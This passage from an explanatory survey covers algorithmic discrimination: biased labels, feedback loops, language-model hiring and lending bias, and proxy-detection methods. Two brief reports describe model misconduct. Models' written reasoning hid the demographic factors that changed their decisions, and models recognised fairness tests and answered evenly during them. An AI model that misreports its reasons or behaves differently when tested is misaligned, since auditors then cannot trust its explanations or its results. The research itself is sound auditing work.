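| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The gap reverses because the people who underreport the most tax tend to hide business income and are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants' returns more often appear to break the rules on claiming children, which inflates credits. Choosing audits by total underreported tax would recover more money, but each audit would cost more.

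Inaccurate predictions also contribute. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the largest cases, the audit rates would be 2.31% and 1.23%, a smaller gap than the model produced. The IRS keeps the details of its real selection system confidential, so the evidence that the system's target caused the disparity is indirect, but the simulated credit model produces rates very close to the actual ones.

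### Labels that record past prejudice

A label is the recorded value of the target for a past case, such as "admitted" or "rejected". When the label is a human decision, a model that predicts it well will reproduce any prejudice in it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that developed a program to sort applications in the 1980s and trained it on the school's earlier admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had.

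*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses how much of such a bias reaches the scores. Suppose reviewers' ratings equal an applicant's true quality plus an error $B$ that depends only on the applicant's sex, and a model predicts those ratings perfectly from the application. If someone rewrites an application so that it appears to come from a man instead of a woman, the average change in score is

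$$\Delta = \Delta_0 + \big(E[B \mid m] - E[B \mid f]\big)\,(\pi_m - \pi_f)$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the change in score that would occur even with unbiased ratings, and $\pi_m$ and $\pi_f$ are the average probabilities that the male and female versions come from a man, given what the model can read. If reviewers favour men by half a point and these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the biased labels raise the male version's score by 0.30 points relative to the female version's. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the increase is only 0.05 points. The bias in the labels therefore affects an applicant's score through proxies for sex.

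In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that Amazon had trained models on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon tried to remove these proxies for gender by editing the programs to treat the terms neutrally, but the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". The company had disbanded the team developing them by early 2017.

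The Amazon case is weaker evidence about labels than the medical school case. Dastin does not say whether the models learned from hiring decisions or only from who had applied, and his sources said the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports controlled experiments on eight prediction tasks. Researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered records. One task was to identify people with high incomes. With the original labels, the model correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, a gap of 8 percentage points. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning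 women as lower earners widened the gap to 21 points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55.

The effect was much smaller in a US employment dataset whose other features were weak proxies for ethnicity. There, relabelling every employed member of the disadvantaged group widened the gap from 5 to 9 points.

### Samples that leave people out

Training data can also contain too few people from a group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* discusses the Framingham heart-risk score, which worked well for white people of European descent but was inaccurate for other populations. SCORE2, a newer European heart-risk calculator, performs worse in the Netherlands for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin.

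Under-representation in the training data harms a group most when the same feature predicts something different for its members. Suppose patients with a certain symptom have a 30% risk of heart disease in group $b$ and a 10% risk in group $a$, and the model cannot tell the groups apart. If the training data include 900 patients with the symptom from group $b$ and 100 from group $a$, the model predicts a 28% risk for everyone with the symptom, nearly three times the true risk in group $a$. With 500 from each group, it predicts 20%, which is more accurate for group $a$ but still wrong for both. If the symptom indicated the same risk in both groups, the mix would hardly matter.

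That may be why missing data did less damage than biased labels in the experiments above. Removing 80% of the women from the income training data widened the gap only from 8 to 9 points. Even removing the disadvantaged group entirely produced a statistically significant increase in only two of the eight tasks. But the unaltered test records may contain older biases, so a stable gap does not mean the models were fair.

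Adding more people from a group to the training data can make the gap wider if their labels are biased. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out altogether produced a smaller gap in six of the eight tasks, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. An organisation that collects more data on a group should therefore check the labels first.

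### When decisions create the next training data

Sometimes people are missing from the data because of an earlier decision about them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person, so past bail decisions determine which outcomes a model can learn from. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem because they can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

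If the model's predictions guide later decisions, an initial imbalance can sustain itself. For example, an agency might inspect benefit claims from two groups of 1,000 people, where 10% of each group commits fraud. It can carry out 200 inspections a year, chooses people at random within each group, and never misses fraud by someone it inspects. In the first year, out of habit, it inspects 120 people in group $a$ and 80 in group $b$. On average it finds 12 frauds in group $a$ and 8 in group $b$, so a model trained on recorded fraud per group member rates group $a$ as 1.5 times as risky.

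What happens in the second year depends on how the agency uses that prediction.

| Round | Inspections, $a$ and $b$ | Frauds found, $a$ and $b$ | Recorded fraud rate, $a$ and $b$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 120 and 80 | 12 and 8 | 1.2% and 0.8% | 1.5 |
| Second year, inspections in proportion to recorded fraud | 120 and 80 | 12 and 8 | 1.2% and 0.8% | 1.5 |
| Second year, three quarters of inspections to the higher-rated group | 150 and 50 | 15 and 5 | 1.5% and 0.5% | 3 |

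The groups are still equally honest under either rule. The proportional rule makes the original habit permanent, and the second year's records match the model's predictions exactly. Under the other rule, the recorded gap grows, and an accuracy check would make the model appear to have underestimated the difference between the groups.

The agency could discover this by dividing the number of frauds it found in each group by the number of inspections in that group, which gives 10% for both groups every time. This requires records of inspections that found nothing. The comparison also fails if inspectors choose people differently in each group. If they inspected people in group $b$ only after a strong tip, a larger share of those inspections would find fraud even though the true rates were equal.

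Random inspections avoid this problem. About 2% of the returns that the IRS audited for 2014 came from a random sample, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to estimate what audits selected by other rules would find. However, random selection puts people with nothing suspicious on their returns through an intensive audit. A lender could similarly approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and accept some extra defaults. Courts cannot reasonably release defendants at random to improve a dataset, so researchers have to rely on statistical corrections, which require assumptions about how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

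## How language models respond to names, dialect and other social signals

The models described so far learn from past cases collected for the task. Many employers and lenders now also use large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text, much of it from the web. A recruiter can paste in a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate, without supplying any past hiring decisions. The model learned any associations with names, dialects or colleges before the recruiter used it, so cleaning up the employer's own records does not remove them.

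### Signals that remain in free text

A lender can delete the sex column from a spreadsheet, but a résumé contains many possible proxies. Removing the first name still leaves details such as a women's college, a society for Black engineers, a career gap after a birth and a home address. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research in which women's résumés more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained words like "repaired" and "competed". An employer would have to rewrite every résumé to remove these signals, and some of them, such as a degree or a second language, are also real qualifications.

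Language models can easily interpret many of these signals. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave résumés invented names, memberships and, for some groups, a language, then asked four models to identify the candidate's ethnic group. For Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, at least 98.5% of answers matched the intended group. The match rate was lower for Native American versions (48%) and white ones (8%), mostly because the models answered that the group could not be determined.

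### How a matched-pair test works

Researchers test whether such a signal changes decisions with a method from field experiments in which human employers receive invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one US experiment with more than 83,000 applications, which Keita and colleagues cite, distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

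The version for language models starts with one résumé. The researcher makes two copies, changes a single signal in one of them, and submits each copy separately with the same instruction. After repeating this for thousands of résumés, the researcher counts the pairs in which the two copies got different answers. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white-named copy got a "yes", $c$ the number in which only the Black-named copy did, and $N$ the number of all pairs, then

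$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 such pairs on each of 14 models. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If names made no systematic difference, the 1,396 split pairs would be like fair coin tosses, and that many tosses would produce 760 or more heads less than once in a thousand tries, let alone 953.

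The gap is a net figure, so it can be small even when many individual answers change. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changing the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names. A model with a gap of zero could still reject many people because of their names, if it did so equally often for both groups.

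### Dialect and résumé ranking in 2024

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is one of two studies from that year that shaped much of the later work. The researchers varied dialect instead of names. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Without mentioning race, they asked 12 models what kind of person would write each text.

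The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the invented defendants were guilty of first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of the dialect users to death, compared with 22.8% of the standard English users. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show an association but don't estimate what would happen in practice.

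When Hofmann and colleagues explicitly asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans, both models gave only positive descriptions. Developers had trained both models on people's ratings of their answers. GPT-3.5 produced more favourable statements about African Americans than GPT-3, which had no such training, but its judgements of African American English were not significantly better. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to developers filtering out open racism and training models against it, without taking comparable steps for the dialect, which web texts often mock.

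Wilson and Caliskan tested how names affect the ranking of résumés. They added names to 554 real résumés and used three models that turn a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each of 571 job descriptions, they selected the 10% of résumés whose numbers were closest to those of the description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White male names did better than Black male names in all 27 comparisons.

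The race result depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, in line with the US population. When they used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models respond to race itself. But real Black applicants tend to have rarer names, so an employer using these models could still disadvantage them.

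### Newer models and hiring

More recent models often favour Black names and women instead. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested on sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by the researcher David Rozado of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women.

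Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main analysis before collecting 40,726 responses, and none of 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically reliable difference. The study was sensitive enough to rule out a hiring penalty as large as one that earlier work reported for rankings, but not a penalty of that size in lending or triage rankings.

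There is less evidence from outside the US. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one Indian study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing names associated with caste, sex or region in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

A model can favour women in hiring but disadvantage them in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet in some cases recommended paying them about 89 cents for each dollar offered to an otherwise identical man. Keita and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions also contained words such as "decisive"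 and the female versions words such as "empathetic". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

Language models' treatment of dialect has improved much less than their treatment of names. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Replacing a white name with a Black one raised the share of answers judging the person hireable by an average of 3 percentage points. Rewriting the text in African American English lowered that share by 31 points, and lowered the share judging the text professional in tone by 77. All 19 models moved in the same direction. The hireability result rests on only 15 pairs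 of texts, but the size and consistency of the drop make chance an unlikely explanation.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected, and even overcorrected, the bias that auditors can most easily see, such as a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily". Scarce training data may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets are in African American English. Few people write a résumé in dialect, but the effect could matter where software assesses chat messages, interview transcripts or social media posts. An employer might argue that a job requires standard English, but that would not justify a lower score for a warehouse job where writing hardly matters.

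### Neighbourhoods in lending and names in aid requests

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to what an address reveals about a neighbourhood. They made 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications. The first in each pair was a real US application from a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The second had the same income, debt and loan, but gave the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. Three of four small models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood versions.

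The reasons that the models gave for refusing also changed with the neighbourhood. The table covers applications that a model refused in both versions.

| Stated reason | Model and neighbourhood | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, Illinois | 57.9% | 49.6% |
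| "Other" | Mistral-7B, Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The applications contained no credit history. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in refusals, so an auditor who checked only its decisions would have missed the difference in its reasons. An applicant can dispute a claim about collateral but has nothing to dispute when the reason given is "other".

These results probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. It also lacked credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues tested only models far smaller than the leading ones.

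*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is the closest of these tests to a benefits decision. In it, 14 models judged 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants on a five-point scale. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants ranked slightly below white claimants. When asked to divide $10,000 among requests that differed only in the names, most models split it equally. When the requests also told different stories, which made the comparison less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The reason for needing help had a much larger effect, with claimants who blamed outside causes receiving $469 more than those who blamed their own choices.

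### Realistic prompts and reasoning that omits race

Instructions not to discriminate can remove a gap between groups in a simple test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still works when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They used real IT résumés with changed names and four different anti-bias instructions. With a bare prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

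Gaps reached up to 12 percentage points and always favoured Black and female candidates. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the company's language about diversity made little difference to the three commercial models. Asking those models to reason in writing before answering eliminated the racial gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

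The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or sex as a reason for its decision. They also found none when they looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. A recruiter reading the explanations would have seen only ordinary comments about skills and experience.

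*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) partly replicated these findings with the same résumés and an overlapping set of models. The gaps again favoured women and Black candidates, but were only about 3 to 5 points. The models in this study always reasoned before answering, which may explain the smaller gaps.

The study's main contribution is an automatic search for factors that affect decisions without appearing in the reasoning. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decisions. Another writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The program compares the decisions and checks whether the written reasoning cites the factor when they differ. It reports a factor if its effect is statistically reliable and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of those cases.

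The search also found factors other than race and sex that nobody had specified in advance. Signs of fluent English raised loan approvals by 2 to 5 points in three models, and a formal tone raised them by 3 to 4 points in two. Spanish ability raised one model's interview rate by 4 points, although the job description did not mention languages. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants, and the search detected 85% of these planted biases. The search can't find a factor that the first model doesn't propose, and a person still has to decide whether a factor such as English fluency is a legitimate reason to favour an applicant.

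### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Average activations differ between texts about Black and white people, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction, $u$. How far an activation $v$ lies along that direction is its projection, $v \cdot u$. If $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, the edit replaces $v$ with

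$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Suppose the group averages are 3 and 1, so $m$ is 2. An activation with a projection of 2.6 loses 0.6 along $u$, and one with a projection of 1.1 gains 0.9, so both end up at 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumés had no names and the only signal of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or mainly white college. This is good evidence that the models associated the colleges with race, because the researchers had derived the direction used in the edit from entirely different texts. The edit also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

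An employer who rents a commercial model usually cannot access its activations, so the developer would have to make the edit. The method also needs a separate direction for each characteristic, and this study covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female). Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half the bias in two small models and worked poorly with new prompts.

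### From matched pairs to deployed systems

Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately used minimal prompts, so their null results do not settle whether realistic prompts still bring back bias. Their study does show how much a test's design can affect its result. When asked what a request was for, the models described side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, and they ranked all candidates in those comparisons equally. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic signal appeared to, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

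Results can also change with the wording of the prompt. In the mortgage study, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood make-up cut the average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, two paraphrases of the hiring instructions made no detectable difference. A deployer therefore can't assume that a published result, reassuring or alarming, applies to its own prompt, and needs to repeat the test with the model, instructions and kinds of document it uses.

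The applications are also artificial. Wilson and Caliskan drew their résumés from the same public collection as Keita and colleagues, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision. Adding a name can itself change a score. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés with names lower than the same résumés without them, whatever the candidate's sex, and others scored them higher. Most of these tests had no human reviewer, who might correct a model's recommendation or follow it.

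Even a perfectly realistic matched-pair test would miss much indirect discrimination, because it holds fixed the features through which a neutral rule can disadvantage a group. Suppose a model rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and accepts everyone else, and 30% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have such a gap. Changing the names would never change a decision, so the model would pass the test. It would still accept 70% of women and 90% of men, a selection-rate ratio of 0.78.

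## Detecting proxies and measuring their effect

An auditor needs separate tests for proxy capacity, proxy use and differences in outcomes, because swapping names alone would not catch the career-gap rule.

| Question | Test | Result for the career-gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs reveal the characteristic? | Predict sex from the career gap | If equal numbers of men and women apply, 75% of applicants with a gap are women |
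| Does the output depend on the proxy? | Remove the gap from an application and run the model again | "Reject" becomes "accept" |
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Compare selection rates | 70% of women and 90% of men, a ratio of 0.78 |

Whether the data contain a proxy, whether the system uses it, and whether outcomes differ between groups are separate questions. A bank can hold postcodes without using them in its scores, and the masked lending rule that Datta and colleagues describe uses a proxy for race but accepts half of each group.

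### Whether the inputs reveal the characteristic

US lenders have looked for proxies for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this. Staff usually review a model's inputs first, then check which ones correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. Many lenders keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis and a green list of inputs with a clear link to credit. Interviewees complained that regulators had given them no concrete measures or thresholds. One engineer said that outcome testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics.

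Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It works well when a group's share rises steadily with a feature, but can miss other patterns. Mutual information is more flexible, because it measures how much knowing the feature $X$ reduces uncertainty about group membership $Z$, whatever the shape of the relationship:

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} P(x,z)\,\ln\frac{P(x,z)}{P(x)\,P(z)}$$

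The result is zero if the two are unrelated. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) calculated it for the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that researchers often use for testing. The highest value for sex was 0.271, for a feature that describes each person's relationship to the householder. That looks moderate, since a perfect proxy for sex would score about 0.64 in these data, even though 19,715 of the 19,716 "husbands" are men and 2,328 of the 2,331 "wives" are women.

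The score is moderate because it averages over everyone. More than half fall into categories other than "husband" and "wife", such as "not in family", and most of these categories contain similar numbers of men and women. A model could still treat husbands and wives differently, even if it could not infer anyone else's sex.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, used simulations to measure how badly averages can miss such cases. The simulations had 10,000 invented people, 20% of them in a protected group. Each feature in the table has a region of values where about 91% of people belong to that group. Ranking accuracy is the measure used in the health-records study, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The last column gives a cautious estimate of the highest share of group members in any region.

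| Where the feature reveals membership | Correlation | Ranking accuracy | Mutual information | Highest group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of a steady rise | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.263 | 0.89 |
| In one tenth of people, mid-range | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.126 | 0.86 |
| In a yes/no fact true of 1% of people | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.012 | 0.85 |

The mid-range pocket has almost no correlation with membership because members' values are, on average, neither higher nor lower than other people's.

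Training a classifier to predict the characteristic, as Cheng and colleagues did with health records, can also reveal features that act as a proxy only in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys. Neither attendance nor graduation year alone reveals much about a person's sex, but anyone who graduated before the school admitted girls is a man. A classifier given both facts can learn this. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the deployed one, since a simpler model may miss patterns that the deployed model can use.

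A classifier's overall accuracy is an average, so a classifier that scores barely above chance could still identify the 1% of people in the table's last row almost perfectly. An auditor should therefore also check the people about whom the classifier is most confident. However, searching many small groups produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 1,000 harmless feature values and each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking suspicious, about 50 will look suspicious.

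### Sharma's test for single features

Sharma's test looks for the most revealing region of a feature. For a category such as country of birth, each value is a region. For a number such as income, the auditor might sort people by income and cut the list into ten equal parts. The test flags the feature if the group's share in any region $R$ reaches a threshold $T$:

$$\max_{R} P(Z=1 \mid X \in R) \geq T$$

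Small regions can reveal small clusters of group members, but they also make chance results more likely. If each region contains only one person, any region with a group member has a 100% share. Sharma therefore suggests using the lower end of a margin of error instead of the raw share.

The threshold depends on the group's base rate $p$. Let $B$ be how many times as likely members are as non-members to fall in a region. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership inside the region are $B$ times the odds in the whole population. Setting the odds at the threshold, $T/(1-T)$, equal to $Bp/(1-p)$ and solving gives

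$$T = \frac{Bp}{1-p+Bp}$$

When $B = 19$, $T$ is 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population, but 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37, for a group that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would require $B$ to be about 614 for the smaller group, so the test would hardly ever find a proxy for a small minority.

A flagged region can therefore consist mostly of people outside the group. But even at a share of 37%, members are about 12 times as common there as in the population, which seems reason enough to look more closely.

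With $B = 19$, the test flagged "husband" in the Adult data as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam, among other countries, as a proxy for being Asian or a Pacific Islander. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States above all of these, although only 1% of the US-born people in the data were Asian or Pacific Islanders. US birth scored high because it is a good indicator that someone is *not* in the group.

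The formula does not determine $B$, and the choice of $B$ can change whether a feature is flagged. In Californian census data, Sharma flagged education as a proxy for belonging to "some other race", a category covering 11.7% of people. This group made up at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold for $B = 3$. With $B = 19$, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would have passed. Sharma suggests basing $B$ on features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. That makes the test consistent, but it also builds the industry's existing tolerance for proxies into the test.

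The test examines only one feature at a time. In the earlier example of two equal groups, all the renters and none of the homeowners own cars in one group, and the reverse is true in the other. Each group makes up half of the renters and half of the car owners, so both features pass for any $B$ above 1, even though together they identify everyone's group. Sharma acknowledges this limit and recommends checking outcomes as well.

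Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. The company funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, including a technique for altering flagged features so that lenders can keep using them. The experiments used only synthetic and public data, so it is unclear how many inputs to a real credit model the test would flag.

### Whether the output depends on the proxy

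A model may not use a feature with high proxy capacity, either because the feature does not help predict the target or because other inputs predict it better. If the model is a simple formula, an auditor can read the weight on each input. With a more complex model, the auditor can change an input and run the model again, without seeing inside it. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose an applicant scores 0.75 and the bank lends at 0.80 or above. If changing only the postcode raises the score to 0.82, the postcode caused the refusal.

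Datta and colleagues' method requires the model's code and data that record the protected characteristic. Their program checks every intermediate calculation for association with that characteristic and influence on the model's output, and they prove that it finds every case that meets their definition of proxy use.

Changing one feature at a time can produce applicants who could hardly exist. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model for hiring programmers that gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to the applicant's degree subject. If the model adds 0.04 to the score for each year of experience and 0.01 for a computer science degree, changing only a history graduate's subject to computer science raises the score by 0.01, so the subject seems not to matter. But computer science students program throughout their degree, and this test assumes a computer science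 graduate who did no programming at university. If the degree would have given the applicant three more years of experience, the full effect of changing the subject is 0.13.

Unrealistic combinations of features can also cause false alarms. If an auditor changes an applicant's age from 60 to 20 but leaves a 35-year credit history in place, the model's training data contains no similar person, and its output may be arbitrary. The auditor can avoid this by changing related features together, but must then assume how one affects another. An auditor who assumes the degree adds one year of experience will find an effect of 0.05 instead of 0.13.

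Proxies are harder still to test for in photographs and free text. A model that analyses faces may respond to pixels that reveal skin colour. A clean test needs pictures that differ only in skin colour, but changing those pixels also changes the lighting and contrast. Weerts and colleagues think an auditor could easily test whether a model scores a résumé lower for containing the word "women's", but not whether it responds to a writing style more common among women. The matched pairs used to test language models have the same limit, because a researcher has to be able to write both versions.

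### How a control can hide a gap in outcomes

Lenders mostly compare outcomes using the selection-rate ratio and differences in average scores. Many analysts then control for features that might explain a gap, but this can hide discrimination if one of those features is itself a proxy.

Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants who live in a certain postcode and 80% of those who live elsewhere, regardless of group. Of 100 applicants from a protected group, 80 live in the postcode, compared with 20 of 100 applicants from outside the group.

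| Applicants | Members approved | Non-members approved |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the postcode | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Outside the postcode | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Total | 48 of 100 (48%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The overall ratio is 0.67, but comparing people within the same area removes the gap. This does not show that the lender treats the groups fairly, because the postcode rule produces the gap. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of an employer with two jobs, where applicants' own choices might explain the difference, so an auditor cannot tell the two situations apart from the numbers alone. The auditor can at least test whether each control can act as a proxy and report the gap with and without it, so readers can see which one removes the gap.

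Comparing a model's predictions with historical data carries a similar risk. A lawyer told Black and colleagues about a lender that checks each group's predicted default rate against its historical rate. If the model does not widen the historical gap between groups, the lender considers the model low risk. But if Black borrowers defaulted more often partly because earlier lenders charged them higher interest, the lender would be using the result of past discrimination to justify the new model.

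### Inferring race from surnames and addresses

Most of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and deployers often don't. In the US, car lenders and other non-mortgage lenders generally may not collect customers' race or ethnicity, according to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, a 2014 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Lenders and regulators therefore infer race, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula, in which $R$ is race, $S$ the surname and $G$ the neighbourhood:

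$$P(R \mid S, G) \propto P(S \mid R)\,P(R \mid G)$$

The census provides both terms on the right. For example, suppose 0.2% of Black people and 0.1% of white people have a certain surname. In a neighbourhood that is 10% Black and 90% white, multiplying each group's surname rate by its population share gives 0.0002 and 0.0009, so someone with that name has an 18% chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 60% Black and 40% white, the chance is 75%. An analyst can assign each applicant to the most likely group or use the probabilities directly, counting an applicant with that name from the first neighbourhood as 0.18 of a Black applicant. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, a surname is equally common in every neighbourhood.

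The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants who had reported their race and found it more accurate than using surnames or addresses alone. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes an alternative, puts BISG's typical accuracy in the low to mid 80s per cent. The errors are systematic. As the example suggests, BISG tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that in North Carolina voter records, the share of Black voters whom BISG misclassified rose by 3.7 percentage points for every additional $10,000 of neighbourhood income. The language model tested in the same study showed no such pattern.

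*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that BISG can misclassify women who take the surname of a husband of another race. If these women also differ from others in the outcome under study, the errors will not cancel out, and according to the paper, existing statistical corrections are unlikely to fix the problem. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) cites evidence that BISG also works less well for younger people.

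Random errors in racial labels make a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 Black applicants and 70 of 100 white ones, and an analyst mislabels 20 people in each group at random. The apparent approval rates become 54% and 66%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. Systematic errors can also shrink a gap. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that BISG's systematic errors made racial groups look more alike, which pushed the gaps the paper examined towards zero.

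Other systematic errors make a gap look larger. If the analyst mislabels only 20 Black applicants from richer areas, and the lender approved 14 of them, the people still labelled Black have an approval rate of 45%. The group labelled white stays at 70%, so the apparent gap is 25 points. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which errors in inferred race biased approval gaps by up to 43%. A lender close to a legal threshold therefore can't put much trust in a ratio based on inferred race. *Imputing race*, which compares several methods on loans with self-reported race, warns that the choice of method can change a study's conclusions.

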